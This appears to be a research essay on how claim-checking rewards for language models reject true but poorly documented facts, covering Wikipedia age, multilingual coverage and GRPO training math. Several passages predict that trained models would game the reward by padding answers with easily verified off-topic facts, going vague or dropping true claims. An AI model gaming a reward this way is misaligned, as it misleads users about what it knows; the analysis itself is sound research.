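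The older benchmark *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things from real conversations with chatbots. About 52% had no Wikipedia page. For each name, the team stored the usable pages from the top ten Google results, about six on average, and asked 15 models to write a paragraph about its subject. They scored the answers using FActScore's method, with two labels, and concluded that models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

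The models may well be less accurate on obscure subjects, but the sources are probably thinner too. If a subject has a Wikipedia page, the stored evidence usually includes it. Otherwise, the checker depends on whatever else Google returned. The team also removed every name that had no usable pages left, since they could not check it. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes the subjects where a checker would do worst.

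Zhao and colleagues also report a stricter score, which gives an answer one point only if every fact in it is supported. They introduced it partly because the ordinary score leaves out refusals. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest ordinary score, 93.4%, but answered only 73% of the prompts. However, coverage gaps lower the strict score far more. GPT-4o's answers averaged about 27 facts. If each true fact had a 95% chance of confirmation, independently of the others, an entirely correct answer of that length would pass only a quarter of the time.

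### Does precision fall with popularity?

A low score on rare subjects reflects both the model's mistakes and gaps in the checker's sources, since both are more common when little has been written about a subject. Both can also lower scores in parts of a single answer. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography scored worse than facts near the beginning for all three models they tested. They suggest that models start with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A short article is also most likely to contain widely repeated facts, so gaps in coverage may explain part of the decline.

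Some of the rejected claims are false. In a preliminary run of their benchmark, Giordano and Razniewski asked models about the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building. GPT-5.4 said that Bruce Goff designed the house and that it is in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference text contradicts both claims.

They also tested popularity separately. They sorted Wikipedia subjects into three groups by how many statements each subject has in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and drew 200 from each group. For each group, they checked 500 of a model's facts against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision here is the share of a model's facts that this evidence supports.

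| Model | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

Each figure has a sampling error of roughly plus or minus four points, so the differences for Llama 4 Scout mean little. DeepSeek V3.2 clearly did better on popular subjects, as expected from the biography study, but GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on the least popular ones.

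The prompt may explain part of this. It asked for 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 about less popular ones, and told the model to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. A model that follows these instructions closely lists only its safest facts about an obscure subject, and those are also the easiest to confirm. GPT-5.4's restraint with the made-up subjects fits this explanation, which Giordano and Razniewski did not test. The biography study's prompt, by contrast, was just "Tell me a bio of" somebody, and didn't suggest that a short answer was acceptable.

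The least popular group is also not very obscure. Every subject in the benchmark needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten statements in Wikidata, so an engineer with a four-sentence article, like the invented Ana Brezovar, would not have qualified. The test shows that precision doesn't have to fall as subjects get less popular if they have decent articles, but it doesn't show whether this holds for subjects with poor articles or none.

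Even for these subjects, the evidence in the benchmark's main experiment, which covered 20 models, contradicted 7.0% of the claims and neither supported nor contradicted 43.8%. Some claims fell into the second group because the judge read the evidence strictly. For example, one model said that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, and the judge did not count this as supported because the passages mentioned only Kolkata, the city Rajarhat is part of.

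Others probably came from the limit of 20 web pages. For 100 subjects, the team collected up to 200 pages each and had a language model measure how much new information the extra pages added. On average, 20 pages held 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of that in 200. Models tend to repeat widely known facts, so the 20 pages likely cover more than 41% of their claims. But a checker that uses ten search results, as VeriScore does, has only a small part of the information on the web, even for subjects with a proper Wikipedia article.

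### How would Wikipedia itself score?

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing how a checker treats text that is mostly true. GPT-4o-mini compared nearly 150,000 atomic claims from 1,485 Wikipedia biographies with the articles' own sources. The articles included those on all the people in the biography study.

The team checked claims in the main part of an article against the cited pages that are free to read online, and found no support for 26.5% of them. It checked claims in the introduction against the rest of the article, and found no support for 19.3%. The team also tried to trace introductory claims through the article to an outside source, but failed for 82% of them because the sentences that should have backed them had no citation.

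Much of this lack of support has innocent causes. Many articles cite printed books or paywalled pages, which Walden and colleagues call clearly legitimate sources but could not check at scale. Introductions often give dates and places of birth and death that appear nowhere else in the article. Editors also tend to put only one citation in a paragraph, at its start or end. The team examined only sentences with their own citations, and they suspect that support would be lower if they counted every sentence that ought to have one.

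The labels are uncertain too. In a pilot on 160 claims, pairs of human annotators had an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Evidence was also much harder to find when it was spread across two or three sentences, so a checker that must find its own evidence would do worse than one given the right page.

Nobody checked whether the unsupported claims were true. If most of them are, as seems likely for biographies that many people have edited, a checker limited to free web pages would reject about a quarter of the cited claims in a reasonably reliable encyclopedia. If many are false, Wikipedia is a less reliable reference than FActScore and its successors assume, and some "supported" verdicts are also wrong. Either way, part of Wikipedia's content comes from books that these checkers can't access. A language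 model may have learned facts from those books that no editor added to Wikipedia, and the checkers would have no source for them.

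## What goes wrong with recent events and with topics outside English?

A checker may fail to confirm a fact that is publicly available on the web. The fact may have appeared after the checker's copy of its source was made, or it may be in a language the checker doesn't search.

### A copy of Wikipedia from April 2023

By default, the FActScore software that Min and colleagues released still checks claims against a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, which is three and a half years old as of October 2026. Users can replace it with any collection of titled texts, and building the database for all of English Wikipedia takes about eight hours. But a newer copy would shift every model's scores, so researchers who want to compare their results with published ones have a reason to keep the old copy. In their October 2026 reproduction study, Amatya and colleagues also used a copy from 2023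 when they tested how much the evidence source matters.

Coverage (*c*) is zero for events after the copy's date, apart from things announced in advance. When *c* = 0, the probability that an unsupported claim is true equals *p*, the model's accuracy on claims of that kind. The checker rejects every claim about such an event, so a rejection is no evidence of whether the claim is true. If 90% of a model's claims about the events of 2024 are true, then 90% of those the checker rejects are also true.

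An outdated article can do more damage than one that doesn't address a claim, because it gives an answer that is no longer true. Sauli Niinistö was president of Finland from March 2012 to 1 March 2024, when Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister, succeeded him. Suppose a model makes the four claims below in June 2025, and a two-label checker compares them with Wikipedia as of April 2023, before Stubb became a candidate.

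| Claim made in June 2025 | True? | What the 2023 articles contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubb was prime minister from 2014 to 2015 | Yes | The same dates | Supported |
| Stubb is president | Yes | His earlier posts only | Not supported |
| Niinistö left the presidency in March 2024 | Yes | Niinistö as the sitting president | Not supported |
| Niinistö is president | No | Niinistö as the sitting president | Supported |

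The checker is wrong about all three claims about who Finland's president is. If the model names Stubb in 90 of 100 answers and Niinistö in the other 10, it is right 90% of the time, but the checker supports only 10% of its answers. The checker would support all the answers of an older model that has no training data from after 2022 and always names Niinistö.

A third label, "insufficient evidence", helps with only part of this. A checker that reads only Stubb's article finds nothing on the presidency and can give the claim that label. If it searches all of Wikipedia, it also finds the article on the office, which names Niinistö as the holder, and a careful judge would then label the claim "refuted". A reward that penalises only contradicted claims would therefore still penalise this true one, and a wider search makes that more likely.

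Most facts, such as a person's birthplace, have not changed since 2023, however. The biography of an engineer who died in 1970 can be checked against the old copy about as well as against a new one. The copy's age mainly affects claims about living people, current offices, sports records and ongoing events. Updating the source may therefore barely change the average score on a benchmark made up mostly of settled biographies, even if nearly all the verdicts on current events were wrong with the old copy.

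### Stored pages and live search

A checker that searches the live web would find the information about Stubb at once. But a training run has to score thousands of answers, which would take many searches and a lot of time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a reward that needs no searching, timed the existing checkers on 50 samples. VeriScore made about 33 searches per sample. It took 235 seconds running its steps one by one and 11 seconds running them in parallel. The study also reports rate limits, unstable connections and long waits with search services.

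Meta's published training run, described earlier, used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. At 33 searches per answer, one pass through them would need over half a million searches.

Developers can avoid this by downloading pages once and reusing them. Like a copy of Wikipedia, stored pages go out of date, but a team can collect them just before training begins, so that they are months old instead of years old. The team also has to choose the pages before the model has written anything. Pages collected for the prompt "Tell me about Alexander Stubb" will cover Stubb, but they may contain nothing on a treaty or a cousin that the model mentions in its answer, and the checker cannot search for more.

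Live search can also return outdated pages. A news story from 2022 that calls Niinistö the president is still online, and a search may return it beside newer ones. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists among the method's basic assumptions that the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself. A copy of Wikipedia from a single day comes fairly close to meeting that assumption, but the web doesn't. A judge that sees only titles, links and short snippets, as VeriScore's does, may have no dates to show which page is newer.

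Amatya and colleagues provide the only comparison here between the live web and an old copy. They rechecked biography claims, which they had already checked with ten web results each, against the person's article in the 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, and the web had also supported nearly all the claims that the article did. Precision fell by about twenty points for all the models that wrote long answers, including from 35% to roughly 15% for the untrained base model. The order of the models also changed. Two models, including the reproduction of Meta's method, scored below the base model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia.

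Age probably explains very little of that drop. All the models in the comparison started from Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, so their knowledge could extend at most about nine months past the copy, or less if the copy dates from later in the year. The rest of the drop must come from how little a single article covers and from the search, which matched keywords in 25-word windows. The result measures how much a wider source finds. Measuring the effect of age alone would require checking the same claims with the same search against copies of the same articles from different dates, which Wikipedia's public edit history makes possible.

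VeriScore still rejected many true claims when it checked them against the live web. Two members of the team labelled 300 of the claims without seeing its verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The audit doesn't show how many of the wrongly rejected claims the search missed and how many the judge misread.

### Wikipedias differ by language

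*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) compared 19 languages. At the time, English Wikipedia had about 6.8 million pages, and Polish Wikipedia had 1.6 million for 41 million speakers. Bengali Wikipedia had 154,000 for 273 million speakers, about one seventieth as many pages per speaker as Polish. A checker for answers in Bengali can search the small Bengali Wikipedia, or translate the answer and search the English one.

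*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to translate biographies in eight languages into English. A small open model then split them into claims and checked those against English Wikipedia. To test whether translation distorted the score, the team had GPT-4 translate English biographies that people had already labelled claim by claim into the eight languages, then ran them through the whole process. For every language, the average score was within 0.04 of the average from the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

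The choice of translator mattered, though. The score for Chinese was 0.09 below the human score with Google Translate and 0.03 below it with GPT-3.5. The team had avoided Google Translate because it didn't keep a person's gender consistent through a text.

Another test used Wikipedia articles from the other languages, translated into English, in place of English Wikipedia. It covered 157 people whose biographies humans had already labelled, but the number varied by language because not everyone has an article in each one. The error was near zero with English Wikipedia, fairly low with French, Spanish and German, and higher with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic.

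The error shrank roughly linearly as the articles got longer. To test this on longer articles, the team drew 10,000 people at random from the Wikipedias and, for each language, kept the 100 with the longest articles who also had an English article. Even these articles were much shorter than their English counterparts.

| Language | Average length of the 100 articles, translated (words) | The same people's English articles (words) |
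|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 |
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 |

Combining several Wikipedias made up for much of this. The error was close to zero with articles from all the European languages together, and also with articles from every language except English. With the Asian languages together, the error was still about 0.2, though this was lower than for any one of them alone. An error of 0.2 presumably means a score about 20 points too low, since a source with little coverage mostly errs by lacking evidence for true claims.

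This way of counting errors favors English Wikipedia, because the ground-truth labels came from the original biography study, whose annotators worked from English Wikipedia. If the Korean article confirms a claim that the English one omits, the labels mark the claim as unsupported, and the disagreement is counted as an error from using the Korean source. The test therefore measures how well other Wikipedias can substitute for the English one, but it can't show what English Wikipedia is missing.

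Chataigner and colleagues translated Wikipedia summaries about 485 people from other languages into English and had the checker compare them with English Wikipedia. The English text usually scored 90 to 100% when compared with itself, and the translated summaries scored much lower. Some of the difference could come from contradictions, translation errors or a poor judge. But if most of the translated statements are true, many of the low scores come from false-refute verdicts on text that Wikipedia editors wrote.

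The main experiment used six open models and scored the answers in three ways. The answers were always in the language being tested, but the language of the prompt and of the Wikipedia used for checking changed.

| Language group | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, local Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource (e.g. Spanish, Japanese) | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
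| Medium-resource (e.g. Korean, Hindi) | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource (e.g. Bengali, Swahili) | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The last two columns show scores for the same answers. Switching from English Wikipedia to the local one lowered scores by 10.8 points in the high-resource group and 13.5 in the medium group. In the low-resource group, scores fell by only 3.2 points, although that group has the smallest Wikipedias.

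That odd result may be partly because the columns differ in more than the source. In the last column, the judge split and checked the text in the original language, and it extracted 53 facts per answer from the low-resource texts, compared with 34 after translation. The two English columns should be nearly identical, but they differ by 1.5 points and 21 facts per answer, so a three-point gap is weak evidence. Japanese and Chinese also scored unusually low against their own Wikipedias. Each of those Wikipedias has about 1.4 million pages, nearly as many as the Polish one, so a weak judge is at least as likely an explanation as limited coverage in the source.

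All 485 people were famous enough to have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages, and many were American. Shafayat and colleagues point out that many local politicians have no English article, so a checker based on English Wikipedia has nothing to compare with an answer about them.

Neither study is good evidence about regional differences, for a similar reason. Shafayat and colleagues asked GPT-4 for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015, and conclude that the models are more accurate about America and Europe. The English biographies averaged 0.632 for leaders from the Americas and between 0.607 and 0.613 for those from Africa, Asia and Europe. Such a small difference could come from the model or from slightly fuller articles on American presidents. They chose 2015 partly because they thought there might be no information online about very recent leaders. The test therefore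 leaves out both recent events and obscure people, and heads of state are the easiest case that remains.

### Missing everywhere, or only in the languages searched

In the invented example of the engineer Ana Brezovar, a Slovene newspaper that anybody can read online reports on the footbridge at Podlesk. A checker could find the report by translating the claim into Slovene before searching, or by starting from the Slovenian place name. No search in any language would find a fact that survives only in a parish register or in the memory of somebody's grandchildren. The judge can't tell these two cases apart, but more searching can fix only the first. In the second, the best a checker can do is report that it can't verify the claim.

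Judges also have to accept foreign-language evidence once they get it. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents find little-known facts about politicians, instructs its judge to treat faithful translations between languages as equivalent evidence and to choose "likely true" when the evidence is thin or ambiguous.

The translation rule adds little overhead and should help any multilingual checker. The lenient rule makes sense when an agent has spent a long search on one politician and the judge must decide whether to discard the result. As a reward for a model that writes from memory, it would encourage plausible inventions, because searching for these also tends to turn up limited evidence about the right person.

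Searching more languages brings back the problem of conflicting sources. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored contradictions between the Wikipedias they combined. Articles may disagree for political reasons, as on a disputed border or a war, or because one of them is out of date. If a small Wikipedia with few editors still lists a former president as the current one, the combined source contains both the old claim and the new one, and a judge that accepts any supporting passage will mark both as supported.

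These gaps affect English answers only when a model states in English a fact that is documented only in another language, such as Swahili. The ECLEKTIC dataset (2025), built by Szpektor, Tsarfaty, Eyal and colleagues, measures how well models transfer knowledge between languages. Its questions cover topics that have a Wikipedia article in some of 12 languages but not in others. Each question is based on an existing article and translated into the other 11 languages, and the model answers from memory. If models transfer little, such facts will seldom reach an English checker. As models get better at it, they will state more facts that English Wikipedia lacks, and the checker will reject more true claims unless somebody widens its source.

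### Is it the source or the model?

A model may score low on recent events, or on places that little has been written about in English, either because the checker's source lacks the evidence or because the model got the facts wrong. The same is true of obscure subjects.

One way to separate gaps in the source from other causes of low scores is to keep the source fixed and change the model. In the Shafayat and colleagues study, GPT-3.5's biographies of national leaders in Bengali scored 0.12 and GPT-4's scored 0.58. The study translated both models' answers and checked them against the same English articles. In English, switching models raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.62. GPT-3.5's low score in Bengali was therefore mostly due to the model or to the translation of its poor Bengali, and gaps in the source could explain only a minor part.

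The first two columns of the table of 19 languages allow a similar comparison, since both use English Wikipedia. Asking in the local language instead of English lowered the low-resource score by 9.3 points and the high-resource score by 0.9. Because only the language of the prompt changed, missing articles can't explain the drop unless local-language prompts also produce facts that English Wikipedia doesn't have. No one checked whether the rejected claims included such facts.

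A more direct test would leave out the model. Researchers would take statements from a Bengali or Swahili article on a subject with no English article, finding such subjects with Szpektor and colleagues' method. They would confirm by hand that the statements are true, translate them and give them to the checker. Every rejection would then be the checker's mistake, and the share of statements it supports would be an estimate of the coverage *c*. For recent events, the same test would check statements from the current version of an article against the April 2023 version. Checking them again against the current version would show how much of the loss is due to age, since any statement the checker still rejects has failed for some other reason.

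Measuring the model's accuracy *p* requires a test that doesn't depend on the checker's source, such as short questions with an answer key that people write after the event. Suppose a model answers 60% of such questions about 2024 correctly, and the checker supports 15% of its claims on the same topics. Under the earlier assumptions, the checker supports a share *pc* of all claims, so *c* = 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, and even a perfect model would score only 25%.

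This division works only where the source contains nothing on the question. On the Finnish presidency, the 2023 copy also supports answers that are now wrong, and part of the 15% could be answers that name Niinistö. Questions about offices and records therefore need a separate count that lists both the old and the new answer, so that outdated answers aren't counted as correct.

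## How would wrong rejections change what a trained model says?

Without a direct measurement of how wrong rejections change a model's answers, we can only predict the effect from the formulas for the reward and the training algorithm. These predictions assume, as before, that the source contains no falsehoods and the judge makes no mistakes. The probabilities are illustrative.

### When a claim is worth including

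If a claim is true with probability *p* and has coverage *c*, a checker supports it with probability *q* = *pc*. Equally reliable claims can therefore have very different values of *q*. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time both about where politicians were born and about what minor engineers designed. If coverage is 0.95 for birthplaces and 0.5 for designs, the checker supports about 86% of the birthplace claims and 45% of the design claims.

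The simplest support-based reward is precision, *F*/*T*, where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims in the answer. One more claim raises the expected precision if

$$\frac{F+q}{T+1}>\frac{F}{T}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{F}{T}$$

So adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the checker is more likely to support it than an average claim already in the answer. If 8 of 10 claims have support, the threshold is 0.8. The birthplace claim passes, but the design claim would fail even if the model never got it wrong, because its *q* can't exceed the coverage of 0.5. The birthplace claim would pass even if the model got it right only 85% of the time, with *q* at 0.81.

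The distortion comes from differences in coverage between claims, not from low coverage alone. If every claim had a coverage of 0.5, *F* and *q* would both fall by half, and claims would pass or fail in the same order of reliability as with a perfect source.

The same distinction appears in research on checkers for mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of checker errors in reinforcement learning. When errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they scale the training signal by

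$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. A checker that accepts nothing false and misses a fixed share 1 − *c* of everything true has *J* = *c*. With *c* = 0.5 the signal is half as strong but points the same way, and errors of this type mostly slow learning down. Coverage gaps don't fit this formula, because they depend on what a claim is about. The survey has one close parallel. A checker that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

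### The threshold in Meta's reward

Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate reward than precision. An answer that doesn't follow the required layout, a passage of reasoning followed by the answer itself, gets −1. Any other answer gets

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. For the third, the original model (Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters) writes its own answer to the question and then judges, with no evidence to consult, which of the two answers is better. The study's main model was trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it got no separate reward for detail. Variants used λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1.

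Leaving the judge's preference aside, one more claim raises this reward if

$$q>\frac{F/(T+1)}{1+\lambda\,(T+2)\,\log\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

The table uses natural logarithms and gives the threshold for an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10. The last column gives the coverage a claim needs if the model is right about it 90% of the time.

| Reward | Threshold for *q* | Coverage needed when *p* = 0.9 |
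|---|---|---|
| Plain precision, *F*/*T* | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Meta's main setting, λ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Under all four rewards, making a claim with *p* = 0.9 raises the reward when coverage is 0.95 and lowers it when coverage is 0.5. The credit for detail lowers the threshold for making a claim, but not nearly enough to include claims with half the usual coverage.

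The extra 1 in the denominator prevents an error, but it also rewards the policy for listing more facts, as long as they are about as easy to confirm as the rest. Under plain precision, one claim with *q* = 0.9 scores the same as ten of them. Under Meta's first term, one such claim scores 0.45 and ten score 0.82. This may be why the variant trained on the first term alone ended with more supported facts per answer than the original model (30.0 against 23.5). The reward penalises claims that are harder to confirm than the others in the answer, rather than length itself.

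The threshold also rises as the model improves. Meta's model began reinforcement learning with about 17.5 supported claims per answer and a precision of 56%, which puts the threshold near 0.54. It finished with 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims, which puts the threshold near 0.71. Both thresholds are rough because these figures are averages over the test sets. A claim with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.7 has *q* = 0.63, so including it would have raised the reward at the start of training and lowered it at the end.

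The judge's preference can still make some of these claims worth including. In the answer with 8 of 10 claims supported, adding a claim with *q* = 0.45 lowers the first term by about 0.023. Winning the judge's vote adds 0.1, so the claim still raises the expected reward if it increases the answer's chance of winning that vote by more than 23 percentage points. A claim that the checker never supports would have to increase it by more than 61 points. It is unknown how much one obscure detail sways an eight-billion-parameter judge, but 61 points seems unlikely. In longer answers, each claim affects the first term less, so the judge's vote matters more by comparison.

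### What GRPO compares

Meta's run used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and four in Meta's run, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so an unsupported claim also lowers the advantage of the supported claims around it.

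Suppose four sampled answers describe Ana Brezovar, the invented engineer whose short Wikipedia article omits her footbridge. The checker supports the four facts in her article and finds nothing about the bridge. In the last two columns, the judge prefers the first three answers to the original model's answer and rejects the fourth for straying from the question.

| Answer | *F* / *T* | Reward without the judge | Advantage | Reward with the judge | Advantage |
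|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four documented facts | 4 / 4 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.90 | +0.07 |
| The four facts and the footbridge (true) | 4 / 5 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| The four facts and an opera house (false) | 4 / 5 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| The four facts and three about the university in Ljubljana | 7 / 7 | 0.88 | +0.12 | 0.88 | +0.05 |

Training reduces the likelihood of the true footbridge answer as much as that of the opera house answer. Even if the judge preferred only the footbridge answer, that answer would score 0.77, less than the 0.80 for the answer that leaves the bridge out. The judge's vote puts the plain answer ahead of the padded one, but the padded one still scores above average, so GRPO reinforces both.

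Now suppose that neither Wikipedia nor the search results contain anything about Brezovar. Every answer about her then has *F* = 0, and the first term is 0 whether the answer makes one true claim or twenty false ones. All the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing about facts from such a group under GRPO. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing earlier outputs in training, points out the same problem for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. According to Gupta and Joshi, groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

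A complete coverage gap is therefore less harmful to true claims than a partial one, at least directly. If the checker can't find evidence for any claim about a subject, its verdicts give the policy no incentive to drop one fact and keep another. The judge still affects training, and its scores are now the only thing that separates the answers. If it gives higher scores to confident detail, training reinforces confident detail, whether true or invented.

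The other is the chance to change the subject. If three answers are about the undocumented engineer and the fourth lists seven documented facts about the history of bridges, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.88. The fourth answer's advantage is about +0.66, five times that of the padded answer in the table.

How strongly a small difference in reward affects training depends on the version of GRPO. The original divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When three of four answers tie and one does better, the better one always gets +1.73 and the others −0.58, however small the gap. An answer with one lucky confirmation on a thinly documented subject would then get as much reinforcement as one that changed the subject completely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely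 differ. It also criticises the original for dividing each answer's update by its length, which favours brevity among answers with above-average rewards. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. Meta's team followed it, so larger gaps in reward produced larger updates in their run.

A policy also learns only from answers it samples. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a certain trigger. The damage tracked how much reward the trigger gained, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. Changing the subject may be rare at first. If a model does it in one answer out of 1,000, about 16 of 4,000 groups of four answers would contain an example. The model doesn't have to discover how to leave out an obscure fact, because some sampled answers already omit it while others mention it.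 Omission is therefore more likely to appear early, even though changing the subject gains more reward per answer.

Meta's run may have had few groups like Brezovar's. The team generated its training prompts with another language model and published eight random samples. These cover topics such as domain-name servers, credit-card interest and anti-reflective coatings, and none is about a particular person. If these are typical, any effect on obscure biographies would have to come from a habit the model learned on better-documented topics.

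### Can the policy tell coverage from accuracy?

The policy is never given the coverage for a claim. It can respond only to differences between claims that show up in its own computation, such as how familiar the subject is. *p* and *c* usually both rise as a subject gets more familiar.

This makes the prediction less certain than it looks from the arithmetic. A model that learned to leave out claims it is unsure of would score almost as well as one that learned to leave out poorly documented claims, and the designers want the first behavior. The two behaviors differ only on facts that the model knows well and the source lacks. If few of these facts come up in training, the model has little incentive to learn the difference and might keep stating them.

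They might equally well disappear. If the policy learns to leave out claims about unfamiliar subjects, it will drop the footbridge along with its guesses about other obscure engineers, even though it has learned that fact correctly. It could also become more cautious about everything, because rejected true claims make its confidence look less reliable than it is. The reward formula doesn't determine which of these happens, so it has to be tested.

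### How far the policy would move

Many training runs use the objective introduced at the start, which penalises drift from the reference model (usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning) with strength β. The best possible policy under it has a simple formula. For a single prompt, let π_ref(*y*) be the reference model's probability of answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) its expected reward. The best policy is

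$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Substituting the definition of π* shows that every policy π satisfies

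$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The left side is the objective. Only the last term on the right depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

As a toy case, take a prompt with two possible one-claim answers that the reference model gives equally often. Both claims are true 90% of the time. The source covers the first completely and the second only a third of the time, so under plain precision their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. With β = 0.5, the odds between them become

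$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=e^{(0.9-0.3)/0.5}=e^{1.2}\approx 3.3$$

The policy now gives the well-documented answer 77% of the time and the other answer 23%, instead of 50% each. The whole shift comes from gaps in the source. With a complete source, both answers would receive a reward of 0.9, and the policy would still give each half the time.

A weaker penalty lets the policy move further. At β = 0.2, the odds become 20 to 1. The formula never brings an answer's probability to zero, so anyone who samples often enough can still get the poorly covered fact. The formula describes only what the model says, not what it still knows.

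The original GRPO algorithm departs from this formula. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out what it converges to. It divides rewards by their standard deviation, which in effect weakens the KL penalty when the rewards are close together. For two answers with fixed rewards and very large groups, the result depends only on which reward is higher. In the toy case, their formula with β = 0.5 turns even odds into about 95 to 5, and would do the same if the rewards were 0.90 and 0.89. Subtracting only the mean and penalising the KL divergence directly restores the exponential form. Meta's team subtracted only the mean, so the milder exponential formula is probably the better guide to their run.

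Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied GRPO with yes-or-no rewards. Under idealised conditions, including a model flexible enough to represent any policy, the checker ends up accepting a larger share of the trained model's answers than of the reference model's. Gupta and Joshi note that this result does not require the checker to be right, so GRPO also amplifies mistaken acceptances. By the same logic, it makes wrongly rejected answers rarer.

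Some runs use no penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets β to zero, arguing that a rule-based checker for mathematics, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy drifts. A claim checker with coverage gaps can't be relied on to do the same. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest expected reward, so in the toy case the model would stop stating the poorly covered fact. Real runs stop well short of that. Meta's run made a single pass through its prompts in small steps, so these optima show which way training pushes a model but little about how far it moves.

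### Four ways to avoid a rejection

A policy that loses reward for a true but undocumented claim can avoid this penalty in four ways, each of which would show up differently in the model's answers.

| Response | In the Brezovar example | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the claim | The answer ends with her studies | The footbridge disappears from open-ended answers, but the model still names her when somebody asks who designed it |
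| Speak generally | "She worked on bridges" | Answers contain fewer names, dates and numbers, while the number of claims holds steady |
| Change the subject | Facts about the university in Ljubljana | More of the supported claims concern something other than the person in the question, especially for obscure people |
| Abstain | "I don't have information about her work" | The model declines questions that it answered correctly before training, mostly where coverage is low |

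Omission is the hardest of these to interpret, because training is supposed to remove false claims. When Meta's trained model described Bellevue Hospital in New York, it correctly left out the original model's number of annual emergency visits, which was false. A fall in the total number of claims therefore doesn't show that training removed true ones. A better test is to compare true claims that the model knew equally well before training but that the fact checker's sources cover unequally. If the poorly covered claims disappear faster, poor coverage is the likely cause.

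Vague claims are safer than specific ones even when the checker has a perfect source. Any evidence that Brezovar designed the footbridge at Podlesk also shows that she worked on bridges, so the vaguer claim is at least as likely to be supported. Gaps in the source increase this advantage, since a short article may mention her work on bridges without naming any of them. To attribute a model's vagueness to the checker's wrong rejections, a researcher would have to show that it increases most on topics the source covers thinly.

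A change of subject is easy to spot in an extreme case such as the Leon Wildes answer, which discussed immigration law instead of Wildes, but milder padding is harder to see. Some context about a university belongs in a good biography, so a relevance judge that compares whole answers may accept three sentences of it. Counting the claims that are about the person asked for would expose this padding.

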